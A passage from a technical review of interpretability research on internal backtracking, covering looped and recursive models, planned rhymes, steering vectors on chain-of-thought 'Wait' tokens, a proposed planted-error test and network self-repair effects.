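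These networks were trained with the method of Bansal and colleagues, which first runs the network for a random number of iterations, then trains it to reach the solution from the resulting state in a further random number of iterations. This teaches the network to improve partial solutions that contain errors, by whatever process works. Recovery is therefore expected from this training and does not by itself favour any of the explanations.

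### Transplants in looped and recursive models

Later work on looped language models also shows that access to the input matters. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, added random noise to the state from which the loop starts. In five models that receive the prompt only once, noise four times as large as that state led to broken or unrelated text. Three models that receive the prompt again on every repeat, including Huginn, produced about as many fluent and on-topic answers as without noise, even when the noise was 50 times as large as the state. The wording of their answers often changed.

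This limits what a plan patch could show in Huginn. Cui and Ye watched its answers change but did not transplant any states. An experimenter could copy a state in which "fish" leads into a run where "echinoderm" has taken over, and would probably see "echinoderm" return. But Huginn is trained from random starting states and keeps receiving the question, so "echinoderm" could return without any signal that "fish" was a dead end. Wang and Reid's finding that edits last only about two repeats is consistent with this.

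The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small recursive network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. In each cycle, it updates a low-level state several times and a high-level state once. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, copied these states between steps and between puzzles. On Sudoku, copying a later high-level state into an earlier step of the same puzzle slightly improved accuracy, while copying an earlier one into a later step reduced it. The later state works like a sound partial plan here, because the model continued from it and did slightly better.

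Patching in states from other puzzles caused lasting errors. On Sudoku, a high-level state from another puzzle shifted the answer towards that puzzle's constraints and changed some of the given digits. On 30 by 30 mazes, a low-level state from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points when Rodrigues and Kang inserted it at step 4 or later. The model runs for 16 steps, so it still had many left after the earliest of these patches, but it often failed to recover. The HRM also receives its puzzle at every low-level update, so access to the input isn't enough for recovery.

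*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) finds that the HRM has several fixed points for the same puzzle, meaning states that the update leaves unchanged, and that some correspond to wrong solutions. The model tends to stay at whichever it reaches first, usually the one closest to its starting state. This could explain a failure to recover from a doomed plan, since the plan may place the HRM near a fixed point with a wrong solution. Such a failure would show that the model did not correct this plan in the time available, but the model might still be able to withdraw a plan it had built itself.

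The design of the network also affects how long a patch lasts. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) compares a puzzle solver that uses attention with one that uses simpler layers, called an MLP. After each model had found the answer, the researchers disturbed it in the direction where disturbances grow most. The disturbance disappeared within 16 steps in the attention model but persisted in the MLP model. A patch might therefore disappear from one model and remain in another for reasons unrelated to whether the plan is doomed.

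Small disturbances also may not show what a large patch would do. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that, in a stable regime, a looped transformer's final state depends on the input but not on small changes to the starting state. Patching in a whole alternative plan is a large change, which the proof doesn't cover, and it could lead the network to a different fixed point.

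Finally, a network may settle into a repeating cycle rather than a single state. Anil and colleagues describe a path-independent maze solver whose states keep cycling, and *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that each layer in a loop often reaches its own fixed point, so the state follows a repeating cycle from layer to layer. An experimenter who decoded the plan at different layers might see it switch back and forth even though the computation had settled. Readings should therefore come from the same layer on every repeat and continue long enough to reveal any cycle.

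### The order and place of erasure

Recovery alone cannot distinguish settling from retraction, so the experimenter has to track each square. A plan that leads into a dead end but stops short of the wall is especially useful. In the example above, the patched path ends at square 7 and the passage ends at square 9. A network that finds the dead end by extending its plan should add squares 8 and 9 before it removes any squares.

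In the simplest kind of settling, every square moves towards its final value at the same time. Suppose the patched squares 5, 6 and 7 start at 1, their final value is 0, and each step halves the remaining difference. All three fall to 0.5 after one step and 0.25 after two. If square 10 starts at 0 and its final value is 1, it rises to 0.5 and then 0.75 over the same two steps. The patched-in plan never grows, and the replacement appears while the patched-in plan is fading.

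| Process | First change | Erasure | Right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Path grows from 7 to 9 | Starts at 9, stops at 4 | Grows after the erasure |
| Settling, all squares together | Squares 5–7 begin to fade | Same rate at every patched square | Grows during the erasure |
| Dead-end filling | Negative values spread from 9 towards 7 | Reaches the patched squares from the wall side | May be active already |
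| Restart | Path grows from 7 to 9 | Includes the trunk | Grows after the trunk returns |

Moving the wall is another way to tell backtracking from settling. If the passage ended at square 12 instead of 9, a backtracking model would retract at step 10 instead of step 7, because the path would take three more steps to reach the wall. In the simplest kind of settling, squares 5–7 would start to fade immediately in both mazes.

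Order alone is not enough to show backtracking, because a network that only passes information between neighbours may also correct its errors in sequence. Bansal and colleagues found a possible example in a task with no branches, where each output is 0 if the sum of the bits up to that point is even and 1 if it is odd. After the network had solved a string, they flipped one input bit, which made every output from that position onward wrong. Recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit got closer to the end of the string. This would happen if the correction travelled along the string one position at a time. A maze solver could likewise remove a route step by step without having tried it.

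The trunk can also be misleading because squares 1–4 in the example belong to the correct solution, so they would remain active under settling as well as under backtracking. The maze with two equally short corridors, proposed earlier as a test for restarts, helps here too. A fully path-independent network must finish with the same corridor whatever it starts with, so it would replace the unusual corridor the experimenter patched in. If the patched corridor remains, this kind of settling cannot be the explanation.

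*Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) measures more generally where an effect stops, by checking whether the effect of disturbing one cell or state stays nearby, remains within a meaningful segment, or spreads across the whole puzzle. For a plan that leads to a wall, the meaningful segment is the failed branch, so the wall's effect should cover the whole branch, however long, and end at the fork.

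The strongest version of the experiment would patch in the doomed plan (squares 5–7) while clamping activity at the wall to its resting value, which suppresses the dead-end signal. If removing the plan depends on the dead-end signal, the path should grow to square 9 and stay there until the clamp ends. If the plan still fades at the usual time, its removal does not depend on that signal. This version would still need the suppression controls described earlier.

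### Replacing a planned rhyme

The best-known replacement of an internal plan in a language model comes from a study of poetry at the AI company Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the researchers found active features for both "rabbit" and "habit". Features are learned components of the activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept.

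When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed "rabbit" and added a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". The earlier words changed as well as the last one, so the patched word influenced how the model composed the line. This is good evidence that the activity at the line break worked as a plan and that the model could write from a replacement plan.

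The experiment did not test retraction, because the researchers removed the original plan themselves. The switch to "habit" resembles a change of branch, but the model did not have to find anything wrong with "rabbit". The switch to "green" is closer to a doomed plan, since "green" does not rhyme with "grab it", but the model followed it anyway. It could still finish the sentence without a rhyme, so the plan never reached a dead end.

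A transformer also stores a plan differently from the DRC. The activations it computed at the line break stay fixed while it writes the second line. Computation at later positions can only stop using that plan or build up activity for another one, so retraction would have to appear there, as the old plan losing influence.

One possible test would forbid the word "rabbit" in the prompt, add the "rabbit" feature at the line break, leave "habit" untouched, and track both words at every later position. The result would count as a retraction only if activity marking "rabbit" as forbidden reduced that word's influence, "habit" then took over, and the usable beginning of the line stayed in place. If "habit" only grew stronger until it overtook "rabbit", the change would be competition. Suppressing the marking activity would help distinguish the two, since only a retraction should depend on it.

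## Interventions on written backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. This working, called a chain of thought, often contains "Wait" or "Hmm" followed by a check or a new attempt. Most interventions on backtracking in language models target this written behaviour, partly because words are easier to count than changes in an internal plan. A model can write "Wait" without backtracking internally, so an intervention may change how often it does one without affecting the other.

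### The word, the approach and the answer

A model can write a word of doubt, change its approach or change its answer, and each can happen without the others. It may write "Wait, let me check", repeat the calculation and get the same result. It may switch from algebra to trial and error without comment and reach the same answer as before. Its answer can also change before it writes anything, as in the reversals Cui and Ye recorded in Huginn.

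In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) measured how often reasoning models express doubt without changing their answer. They sampled traces from three models with 32 billion parameters each (Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1) on five sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions. They then marked the answer proposals, which are sentences where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. Between 84% and 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, but the model proposed it about five to nine times on average in these traces. A word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" followed at least half of the proposals before the last one. Most traces therefore contain expressions of doubt about an answer that never changes. Counting distinct answers would miss any case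 where the model withdrew a faulty step between two proposals.

Counts of backtracking words can also include sentences that revise nothing. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a fixed list of phrases that includes "instead" and "rather than", which are both common in ordinary statements. The paper treats the count as a surface measure that is suitable for comparing conditions but not for counting real revisions. In Cai and colleagues' terms, a "Wait" is at most evidence of reflection (a sign that the current path may be wrong), not of a return to an earlier state.

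Counting words can't measure retraction either. As with the planned rhyme, the wrong step stays in the model's context after the model writes "that is wrong", so retraction would mean that the step no longer influences what follows.

### A steering vector from the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied the base model Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning it (training it further). They collected 300 traces from the reasoning model and used GPT-4o to mark the backtracking in them. They then ran the base model over these traces and recorded its residual stream activations at layer 10. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads and adds to.

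They took the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack, where a token is a word or part of a word. This window usually covers the start of the preceding sentence, so it comes before the "Wait" itself. The steering vector is a difference of two averages:

v = mean activation before backtracks − mean activation over all the sampled positions

When Ward and colleagues added v, a vector computed from the base model's activations, to the reasoning model's activations, the reasoning model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A vector computed from the reasoning model's own activations worked about as well, and its cosine similarity with v was about 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, but only the fine-tuned reasoning model responds to it by writing "wait".

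The vector might only have made the word "wait" more likely, without affecting anything that leads to it. Ward and colleagues checked this with the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's output weights to find the tokens it directly makes more likely. The base model's layer-10 vector did not directly promote "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering. They also tried random noise, the average activation, an amplified copy of the existing activations, and vectors from sentences that set up the problem or made deductions. The backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than all of these. However, noise alone also noticeably raised the share of "Wait" while the text stayed coherent, so part of the steering effect could be a general reaction to disturbed activations.

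The vector works poorly as a probe because the activations point in its direction at many places where no backtrack follows, and some backtracks occur without it. Steering had little effect until its strength was moderate. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. Their experiment is evidence that strong steering along this direction is enough to produce the backtracking words, but not that the model normally relies on it. They scored the steered traces by counting words, so the results don't show whether the model returned to an earlier step.

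Other work supports the idea of several signals. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, compared the same reasoning model with its base version and located a small set of features that promote or suppress the word "wait". *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* found revisions in 3% to 10% of the chunks in reasoning traces. Probes trained on the activations predicted these revisions better than features of the text did, which is useful evidence that something in the activations precedes a revision. At best, the probes caught 47% of revisions at a false alarm rate of 5%. If 5% of chunks contain a revision, only about a third of such a probe's alarms would be correct, so an experimenter who intervened at every alarm would mostly intervene in the wrong places.

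### Stated confidence and the choice to stop

Cheng and colleagues derived their main steering direction from the model's confidence ratings rather than from backtracking. After each answer proposal, they appended the sentence "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the expected rating from the probabilities of the digits. The confidence direction is the average activation for high-confidence proposals minus the average for low-confidence ones. For comparison, they also built a commitment direction, which is the average activation at final proposals, after which the model stops reasoning, minus the average at earlier ones.

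They tested how both directions affect stated confidence and the probability that the next token is a backtracking word. The table shows the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting each direction, using the best version of each direction for each test.

| Model | Backtracking word, confidence direction | Backtracking word, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
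|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.717 | 1.080 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.286 | 1.222 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.089 | 0.563 |

Adding the confidence direction made backtracking words less likely, and subtracting it made them more likely. The effect was about as large as that of the commitment direction, even though the researchers had built the confidence direction without backtracking labels. But the commitment direction barely changed stated confidence.

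Cheng and colleagues also steered the models continuously from a proposal in the middle of a trace. Adding the confidence direction reduced the number of further proposals by 4.18 on average and shortened the remaining text by 1,323 tokens. Subtracting it added 4.75 proposals and 2,511 tokens. Accuracy changed little, but the researchers had chosen the steering strengths partly to keep it near its normal level, so the result does not show that changing backtracking is harmless in general.

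When Cheng and colleagues steered at a low strength from the beginning of each trace, the traces became 8.4% to 20.0% shorter, but accuracy fell on some of the harder questions. Olmo's score on the AIME 2026 mathematics contest dropped from 80.8% to 75.8%. When steering began only after 5,000 tokens, the score was 79.2%. They suggest that too much confidence early on removes backtracking that the model needs at pivotal steps. This is plausible, but the contest has only 30 problems, with four traces for each, so the drop amounts to six of 120 traces. The distilled model, unlike Olmo, did worse with the delay (58.3%) than with steering from the start (60.8%).

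A further comparison measured the effects on backtracking words and on stopping separately. At proposals where a backtracking word normally followed, the researchers either steered the last token or appended a sentence that expressed confidence in the answer. In Olmo, full-strength steering lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 47.9%, while the appended sentence lowered it by only 2.7%. Yet the sentence increased how often Olmo finished reasoning within the next 128 tokens by 15.9%, compared with 10.5% for steering. An intervention can thus suppress a word like "Wait" without having an equally large effect on whether the model continues reasoning.

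### What the asymmetry supports

We would expect the one-way transfer between the two directions if an estimate of confidence influences the choice between "Wait" and stopping, because changing the estimate would change the choice, but changing the choice directly would leave the estimate as it was. A logit lens supports this order. In Olmo, it maps the positive side of the confidence direction to words such as "flawless" and the negative side to words such as "questionable". It maps the positive side of the commitment direction to the tag that ends the reasoning and the negative side to words such as "However" and "But". The confidence direction isn't a copy of the commitment direction, since their average cosine similarity was only 0.028 near the layers where steering worked best.

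The asymmetry has another possible explanation. To test stated confidence, the researchers steered at the end of the appended sentence, where the model is about to write a digit. A direction that mainly favours "But" or the end tag would have little effect there, whether or not confidence normally influences commitment. A stronger test of the order would hold the value along the confidence direction fixed while the model works normally, and check whether backtracking words stop correlating with the quality of its answers.

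The unsteered activations give mixed support. Their position along the confidence direction correlated with commitment in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen (0.64) but not in the distilled model (0.00). In all three models, it was related to the probability of a backtracking word. Some unsteered traces ended with a remark about how much time the model had already spent, so a model can commit without high confidence. Cheng and colleagues note that even if steering along a direction changes a model's behavior, the model may not use that direction to the same extent on its own.

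Even if confidence does control these words, low confidence in an answer does not identify the step that failed, as a dead-end signal must. It might start a check of the whole calculation, which might then find the error, find nothing, or lead to a restart. In the maze, this would be like learning that the route is probably wrong without learning that the left passage is a dead end.

### Is written backtracking decorative?

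*Backtracking is Decorative*, a paper listed for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, challenges the assumption that written backtracking helps reasoning models reach correct answers. According to its abstract, the change of course is determined inside the model before it writes the interrupting word, and removing the internal signal behind that word cuts backtracking roughly in half. Accuracy stayed the same in several model families, on both mathematical and other problems. The abstract does not give the number of problems or the margin of error, so it is unclear how strongly this result counts against a benefit.

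In one model, researchers identified four parts of the mechanism: a sensor, an evaluator of whether the reasoning is on a correct course, a gate that combines the two, and an actuator that produces the word. The base model already had every part except the gate, which reinforcement learning (training by reward) added. The gate appears to be spread over many directions in the activations, because interventions on only a few directions could not reproduce it.

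This account fits the results of Ward and colleagues. Their vector could be an input to the gate, which would explain why it makes a reasoning model backtrack but has no such effect on a base model without a gate. A single direction can succeed here even though simple steering fails to reproduce the gate, because activating an existing gate is easier than replacing a missing one. The match is only suggestive, because their model learned from examples of reasoning and not directly through reinforcement learning.

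The evaluator is the part most relevant to internal backtracking, because a signal that the reasoning has gone wrong could serve as a dead-end signal. But the removal experiment targeted the signal that leads the model to write "Wait". If the evaluator also influences other computation, the model could still abandon a bad step without writing the word. Unchanged accuracy would then show that the model doesn't need the word, but it might still need the retraction. The experiment also left half of the backtracks in place, and these may include the most important ones.

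Zhao, Sun and colleagues tested individual steps of the reasoning, including "aha moments" in which a model stops to verify its work. They changed the numbers in a step slightly, then made the model answer immediately and measured how much its confidence in the answer had changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with errors in them. Their True-Thinking Score averages the two effects:

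score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps corrupted|)

The second condition matters for verification. Suppose a check repeats a correct calculation. Corrupting the check may change the model's confidence by only 0.02, because the earlier calculation still supports the answer. If the earlier calculation is wrong, corrupting the check may change confidence by 0.60. The score is the average of the two changes, 0.31, whereas testing only with intact steps would have made the check look useless.

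Most steps scored low. A Qwen 2.5 model's steps on AIME problems averaged about 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. About 12% of this model's verification steps scored below 0.005, as did 21% of a Nemotron model's. For these low-scoring verification steps, corrupting the earlier steps could make a correct answer wrong even when the verification step contained enough correct reasoning to recover the right answer.

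So some written checks are decorative in the strict sense that the model's answer does not depend on them. But 79% to 88% of checks scored above that very low threshold, so the figures do not show that most are decorative. The method also suits arithmetic better than changes of approach, because a sentence such as "this can't work, try another method" has no numbers to change, and its benefit may appear only many steps later.

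### Why average accuracy can hide useful revisions

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied when revisions occur. They generated 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems, and used the same model with its reasoning mode off to score how strongly each line backtracked. On the 2024 problems, at least 93% of correct traces contained a backtrack of lower-middle severity or above. The first such backtrack came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and about 3,000 in wrong ones.

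The difference was larger in the final twentieth of the traces, where 4% to 5% of lines in correct traces were backtracks at this level, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong ones. Wrong traces also contained more bursts, which are groups of two or more backtracks that each start within 500 words of the next. Wrong traces had about 4.7 bursts each, compared with about 1.8 in correct traces.

An early, isolated repair may help, and a late cluster may indicate that the model is stuck, but the evidence for both is correlational. A hard problem could cause both the wrong answer and the repeated revisions. Comparing correct and wrong traces for the same problem would reduce this concern. To show that early repairs help, researchers would need to remove them and measure how the answer changes.

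*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) trained language models on Sudoku and the number puzzle CountDown, and found that backtracking did not always outperform solving the puzzle several times in parallel. Its benefit depended on features of the task, such as the depth of the search.

If some revisions help and others do harm, removing both can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose 130 of 1,000 traces contain more than one answer, close to the share that Cheng and colleagues found. In 60 of them, a revision turns a wrong answer into a right one, in 40 it does the opposite, and in 30 both answers are wrong. Removing half of the revisions at random would lose 30 correct answers and save 20, so accuracy would fall by one percentage point. With 500 problems and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about two points, so an experiment of that size would probably not detect the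 drop, even though the correct answer in 60 of the 1,000 traces depends on a revision.

A more informative analysis would continue each trace many times from the same proposal, with and without the signal for backtracking, and report results separately for proposals with right and wrong answers. If revisions correct errors, removing the signal should lower final accuracy after wrong proposals, and should either have no effect or prevent some harmful revisions after right ones. This analysis is a suggestion, but it needs only the kind of continuation that Cheng and colleagues already ran.

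### Marking an answer as wrong

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, came closer to inserting a false dead-end signal. They studied three ordinary language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which answer without a long chain of thought. The models had to continue after an answer they had produced themselves, such as "Hillary Clinton" when asked for a politician born in New York City. The models answered correctly when asked separately where she was born, but they took back at most about a quarter of such wrong answers. Yang and Jia call this retraction, but they measure only whether the model acknowledges the error in writing.

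The researchers found a direction that separates right from wrong answers on unrelated trivia questions, and steered the models along it at the last token of the answer. Pushing towards "wrong" made the models take back more than 70% of all answers, and pushing towards "right" reduced the rate to nearly zero. On the birthplace questions, pushing towards "wrong" raised the share of wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B took back from 25.8% to 92.7%. The share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90.1% to 51.6%, because it took back right answers too. Adding a false dead-end signal to a network should likewise make it reject sound paths.

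Yang and Jia also traced how the signal reaches the later text. In a transformer, attention weights determine how much each earlier token counts, and value vectors carry the information it contributes. The researchers copied either the weights or the values from a steered run into an unsteered run. In the unsteered run, they had added "is" after the answer to keep the model from stopping. On the birthplace questions, Llama took back 57.4% of wrong answers without copying, 59.4% with the steered weights and 97.8% with the steered values. This suggests that steering mainly changes the information that the answer's representation passes to later tokens. On questions about the children of celebrities, the values reproduced only part of the effect.

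They also steered Llama on 188 wrong solutions to school maths problems, using GPT-4.1 to find the first incorrect token in each. Steering towards "wrong" at that token and the nine before it led to a correct final answer in 37.8% of cases. Steering towards "right" did so in 17.6%, so a disturbance near the error sometimes helped regardless of its meaning. The difference of about 20 points is therefore better evidence for the signal than the 37.8% alone.

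However, these final answers do not show how the model recovered. It might have rejected the faulty step and kept the rest, or started again. The steering covered tokens before the error, so it could also have prevented the error if the model was free to rewrite those tokens.

Zhao and colleagues selected cases where a model answered correctly until they added a step with altered numbers. They then steered the activations of that step in a direction meant to make the model disregard it. This restored the right answer far more often than steering with random vectors did. A written step can therefore lose its influence while its text remains. But the researchers chose which step the model should disregard, so the model did not have to find the error.

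### The planted-error test

The studies above change how often a model writes "Wait", rejects an answer or relies on a step. None of them combines a known error, an intervention on the model's detection of that error, and separate scores for the steps the model should discard and those it should keep. The following design is a proposal.

Suppose a teacher receives 12 boxes of 8 pens, throws away a quarter of the pens and divides the rest between 2 groups. The experimenter gives a reasoning model this partial solution to continue:

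1. 12 × 8 = 96
2. 96 ÷ 4 = 24
3. 96 − 24 = 62
4. 62 ÷ 2 = 31

Steps 1 and 2 are correct, but the subtraction in step 3 should give 72 instead of 62. Step 4 follows correctly from the wrong number, so it gives each group 31 pens instead of 36. A model that backtracks should withdraw 62 and 31, keep 96 and 24, redo the subtraction, and continue from there.

To find the detection signal, the experimenter would compare the model's activations on many such solutions with those on matched solutions without errors. The errors should vary in kind and size so that the signal does not merely represent a particular number. The experimenter would then suppress the signal where there is an error and add it where there is none, using the controls described for the DRC.

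| Solution | Detection signal | Prediction if the signal causes a backtrack |
|---|---|---|
| Error in step 3 | Unchanged | Rejects 62 and 31, keeps 96 and 24, answers 36 |
| Error in step 3 | Suppressed | Keeps all four steps, answers 31 |
| No error | Unchanged | Keeps all four steps, answers 36 |
| No error | Written in at step 3 | Rejects 72 and 36, keeps 96 and 24, repeats the subtraction |

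In the last case, the model may well reach 36 again, so a successful intervention might not change the final answer. The experimenter should score the rejected steps, the kept steps, the backtracking words and the final answer separately. If suppression removed "Wait" but the model still replaced 62 with 72, the signal would control the word but not the correction. If the model wrote "Wait" and then answered 31, the word would have appeared without a retraction.

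The text alone can't show whether the wrong number has lost its influence. To test that, the experimenter could wait until the model has rejected step 3, then replace the activations at "62" with those from a run where the planted number is 52. The replacement would affect only the tokens after the rejection. If the old number still influences the answer, the model should become more likely to write 26, half of 52. Otherwise, the replacement should make little difference.

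A similar test could show whether the model keeps the correct steps or works them out again. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (Chang, 2026) describes a way to stop a chosen token from attending to an earlier passage while the written text stays the same. The experimenter could block attention to steps 1 and 2 when the model redoes the subtraction. The probability of 72 should fall if the model reuses those steps, and change little if it restarts from the problem statement. A lack of change would be weak evidence of a restart by itself, because other tokens may already carry the results of the blocked steps, a limit Chang also notes.

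A model might treat an experimenter's text differently from its own, so the test should also use errors that the model made itself. Llama did not recover without help from the errors in Yang and Jia's 188 solutions, so these suit a test that adds a detection signal, but there may be no natural signal to suppress. The suppression test needs errors that the model normally notices and corrects.

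## How compensation inside the network confounds the results

When an experimenter changes one part of a network, other parts often change too, and some of those changes offset the intervention. This compensation can cause two opposite errors in a test for backtracking. If a second detector takes over when the experimenter suppresses the first, a real dead-end signal will seem to play no part. If the network cancels an injected signal and returns to its old plan, the return can look like backtracking.

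### A hidden backtrack and a false one

The numbers in both examples are invented. Suppose a network has a wall detector, A, and a backup detector, B, which A partly inhibits. At a dead end, A is 1 and B is 1 − 0.8A, or 0.2. The network retracts its plan when A + B is greater than 0.7.

| Intervention at the dead end | A | B | A + B | Plan retracts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Yes |
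| Suppress the wall detector | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Suppress the backup | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Suppress both | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

As with the OR gate described earlier, an experimenter who suppressed one detector at a time would miss both. The backup would also be hard to find by studying natural dead ends, because it barely activates until the wall detector fails.

The opposite error could occur in the open maze. Suppose the left passage has an activation of 1 in the plan and the right passage has 0.5. A pulse of false dead-end signal lowers the left passage's activation by 0.7, to 0.3. Because the maze still shows that the passage is open, the network then restores a fifth of the activation still missing on every tick.

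| Tick | Left | Right | Decoded plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pulse | 1.00 | 0.50 | Left |
| Pulse | 0.30 | 0.50 | Right |
| 1 tick later | 0.44 | 0.50 | Right |
| 2 ticks later | 0.55 | 0.50 | Left |

Nothing marked the right passage as blocked, and its activation never changed. Yet the decoded plan alone makes it look as if the network tried the right passage, rejected it and went back to the left one. If the representations of the two passages also inhibited each other, activation for the right passage would fall as activation for the left recovered, and the readings would look even more like a retraction.

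### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use two quantities from causal inference to detect compensation. The total effect of an intervention is the change in an outcome when the rest of the network recomputes freely. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep the values they had before the intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the difference as their measure of self-repair:

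compensation = total effect − direct effect

In their example, an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Removing the head should lower the logit by 0.5, but lowers it by only 0.2. The compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the example with two detectors, suppressing the wall detector has a direct effect of −1 on A + B and a total effect of −0.2, so the compensation is 0.8.

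The difference does not always measure compensation. Removing a helpful component can make later components work worse, which makes the difference negative. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

The choice of outcome also matters because a dead-end signal works through later computation, so its direct effect on the final action or word may be close to zero. Most of its total effect would then appear in the difference between the total and direct effects, even if nothing had compensated. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers of a language model had large total effects but almost no direct ones. It would be better to measure something the dead-end signal acts on immediately, such as the activation of the neighbouring square on the path.

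### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Researchers first noticed this kind of compensation in GPT-2 Small, when they removed the heads that normally supplied an answer and "backup" heads became more active. McGrath and colleagues then looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, including one that asked for the sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts.

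They expected the total loss to be at least as large as the direct loss, because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. The total loss was smaller for most prompts and layers. When they removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units and might have taught the network to cope with missing parts.

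The MLP layers, which process each token separately, also compensated, but in a different way. Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted this answer was missing. At the middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was roughly proportional to the direct effect of the missing layer, and at layer 23 of 32, a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

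McGrath and colleagues distinguish erasure from self-repair with a simple model in which the output is y = x + f. Suppose x is normally 1 and an ablation sets it to 0. In erasure, f = −x, so y is 0 before and after the ablation. In self-repair, f is 0 while x is intact but becomes 1 when x is missing, so y is 1 before and after. The ablation has zero total effect in both cases, but erasure was already operating in the intact network, whereas self-repair began only after the ablation.

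Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and tested several models on ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Some of it came from small groups of neurons that normally oppose the head's output and oppose it less once the head is gone. These neurons differed between prompts, and for one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens studied. An experimenter who found which components compensate for a removed dead-end signal on one level might therefore need to search again on the next.

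Another part had a purely mathematical cause. Many language models divide their activations by a number S that grows with the overall size of those activations. Removing a head often makes the activations smaller, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains becomes larger. The resulting change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 15, ΔDE is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The DRC's equations contain no such normalisation, so this should mainly concern experiments on language models.

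### The dose law

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a single explanation does hold, at least in the cases they studied. They propose that the components which seem to step in after an ablation were already acting against the removed signal in the intact model, so removing the signal also removes that opposition.

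They tested this on four language models that judged statements as true or false. Each prompt had a partner that differed only in the fact it stated, so that one was true and the other false. In each model, they found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. They then set the core's activation to different points on a scale. If a is the core's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the partner, then

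a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

The core has its normal value at λ = +1 and the value from the partner prompt at λ = −1. At λ = 0, it is halfway between these values and favours neither answer. The dose used earlier for a false dead-end signal equals (1 − λ)/2, which runs from 0 for no change to 1 for the full natural difference.

An ordinary ablation also corresponds to a point on this scale, but the experimenter does not choose the point. Suppose the core has activations of 3 and 1 on a pair of prompts. Setting it to zero gives λ = −2, well beyond the partner's value. If the activations are 3 and 2, the same ablation gives λ = −5. The sign reversal that Taufeeque and colleagues used on the DRC also applies a dose that varies with the natural values.

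With the core held at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later component contributed to the correct answer. To do this, they replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner prompt and recorded how far the correct answer's lead fell. They computed the partner's value with the core at the opposite dose, −λ. A positive contribution, E, means that the component supports the correct answer, and a negative one that it opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

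E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the component's contribution when the core favours neither answer, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. The component is a counterweight, which opposes the core, if γ is negative, and a relay, which passes on the core's signal, if γ is positive.

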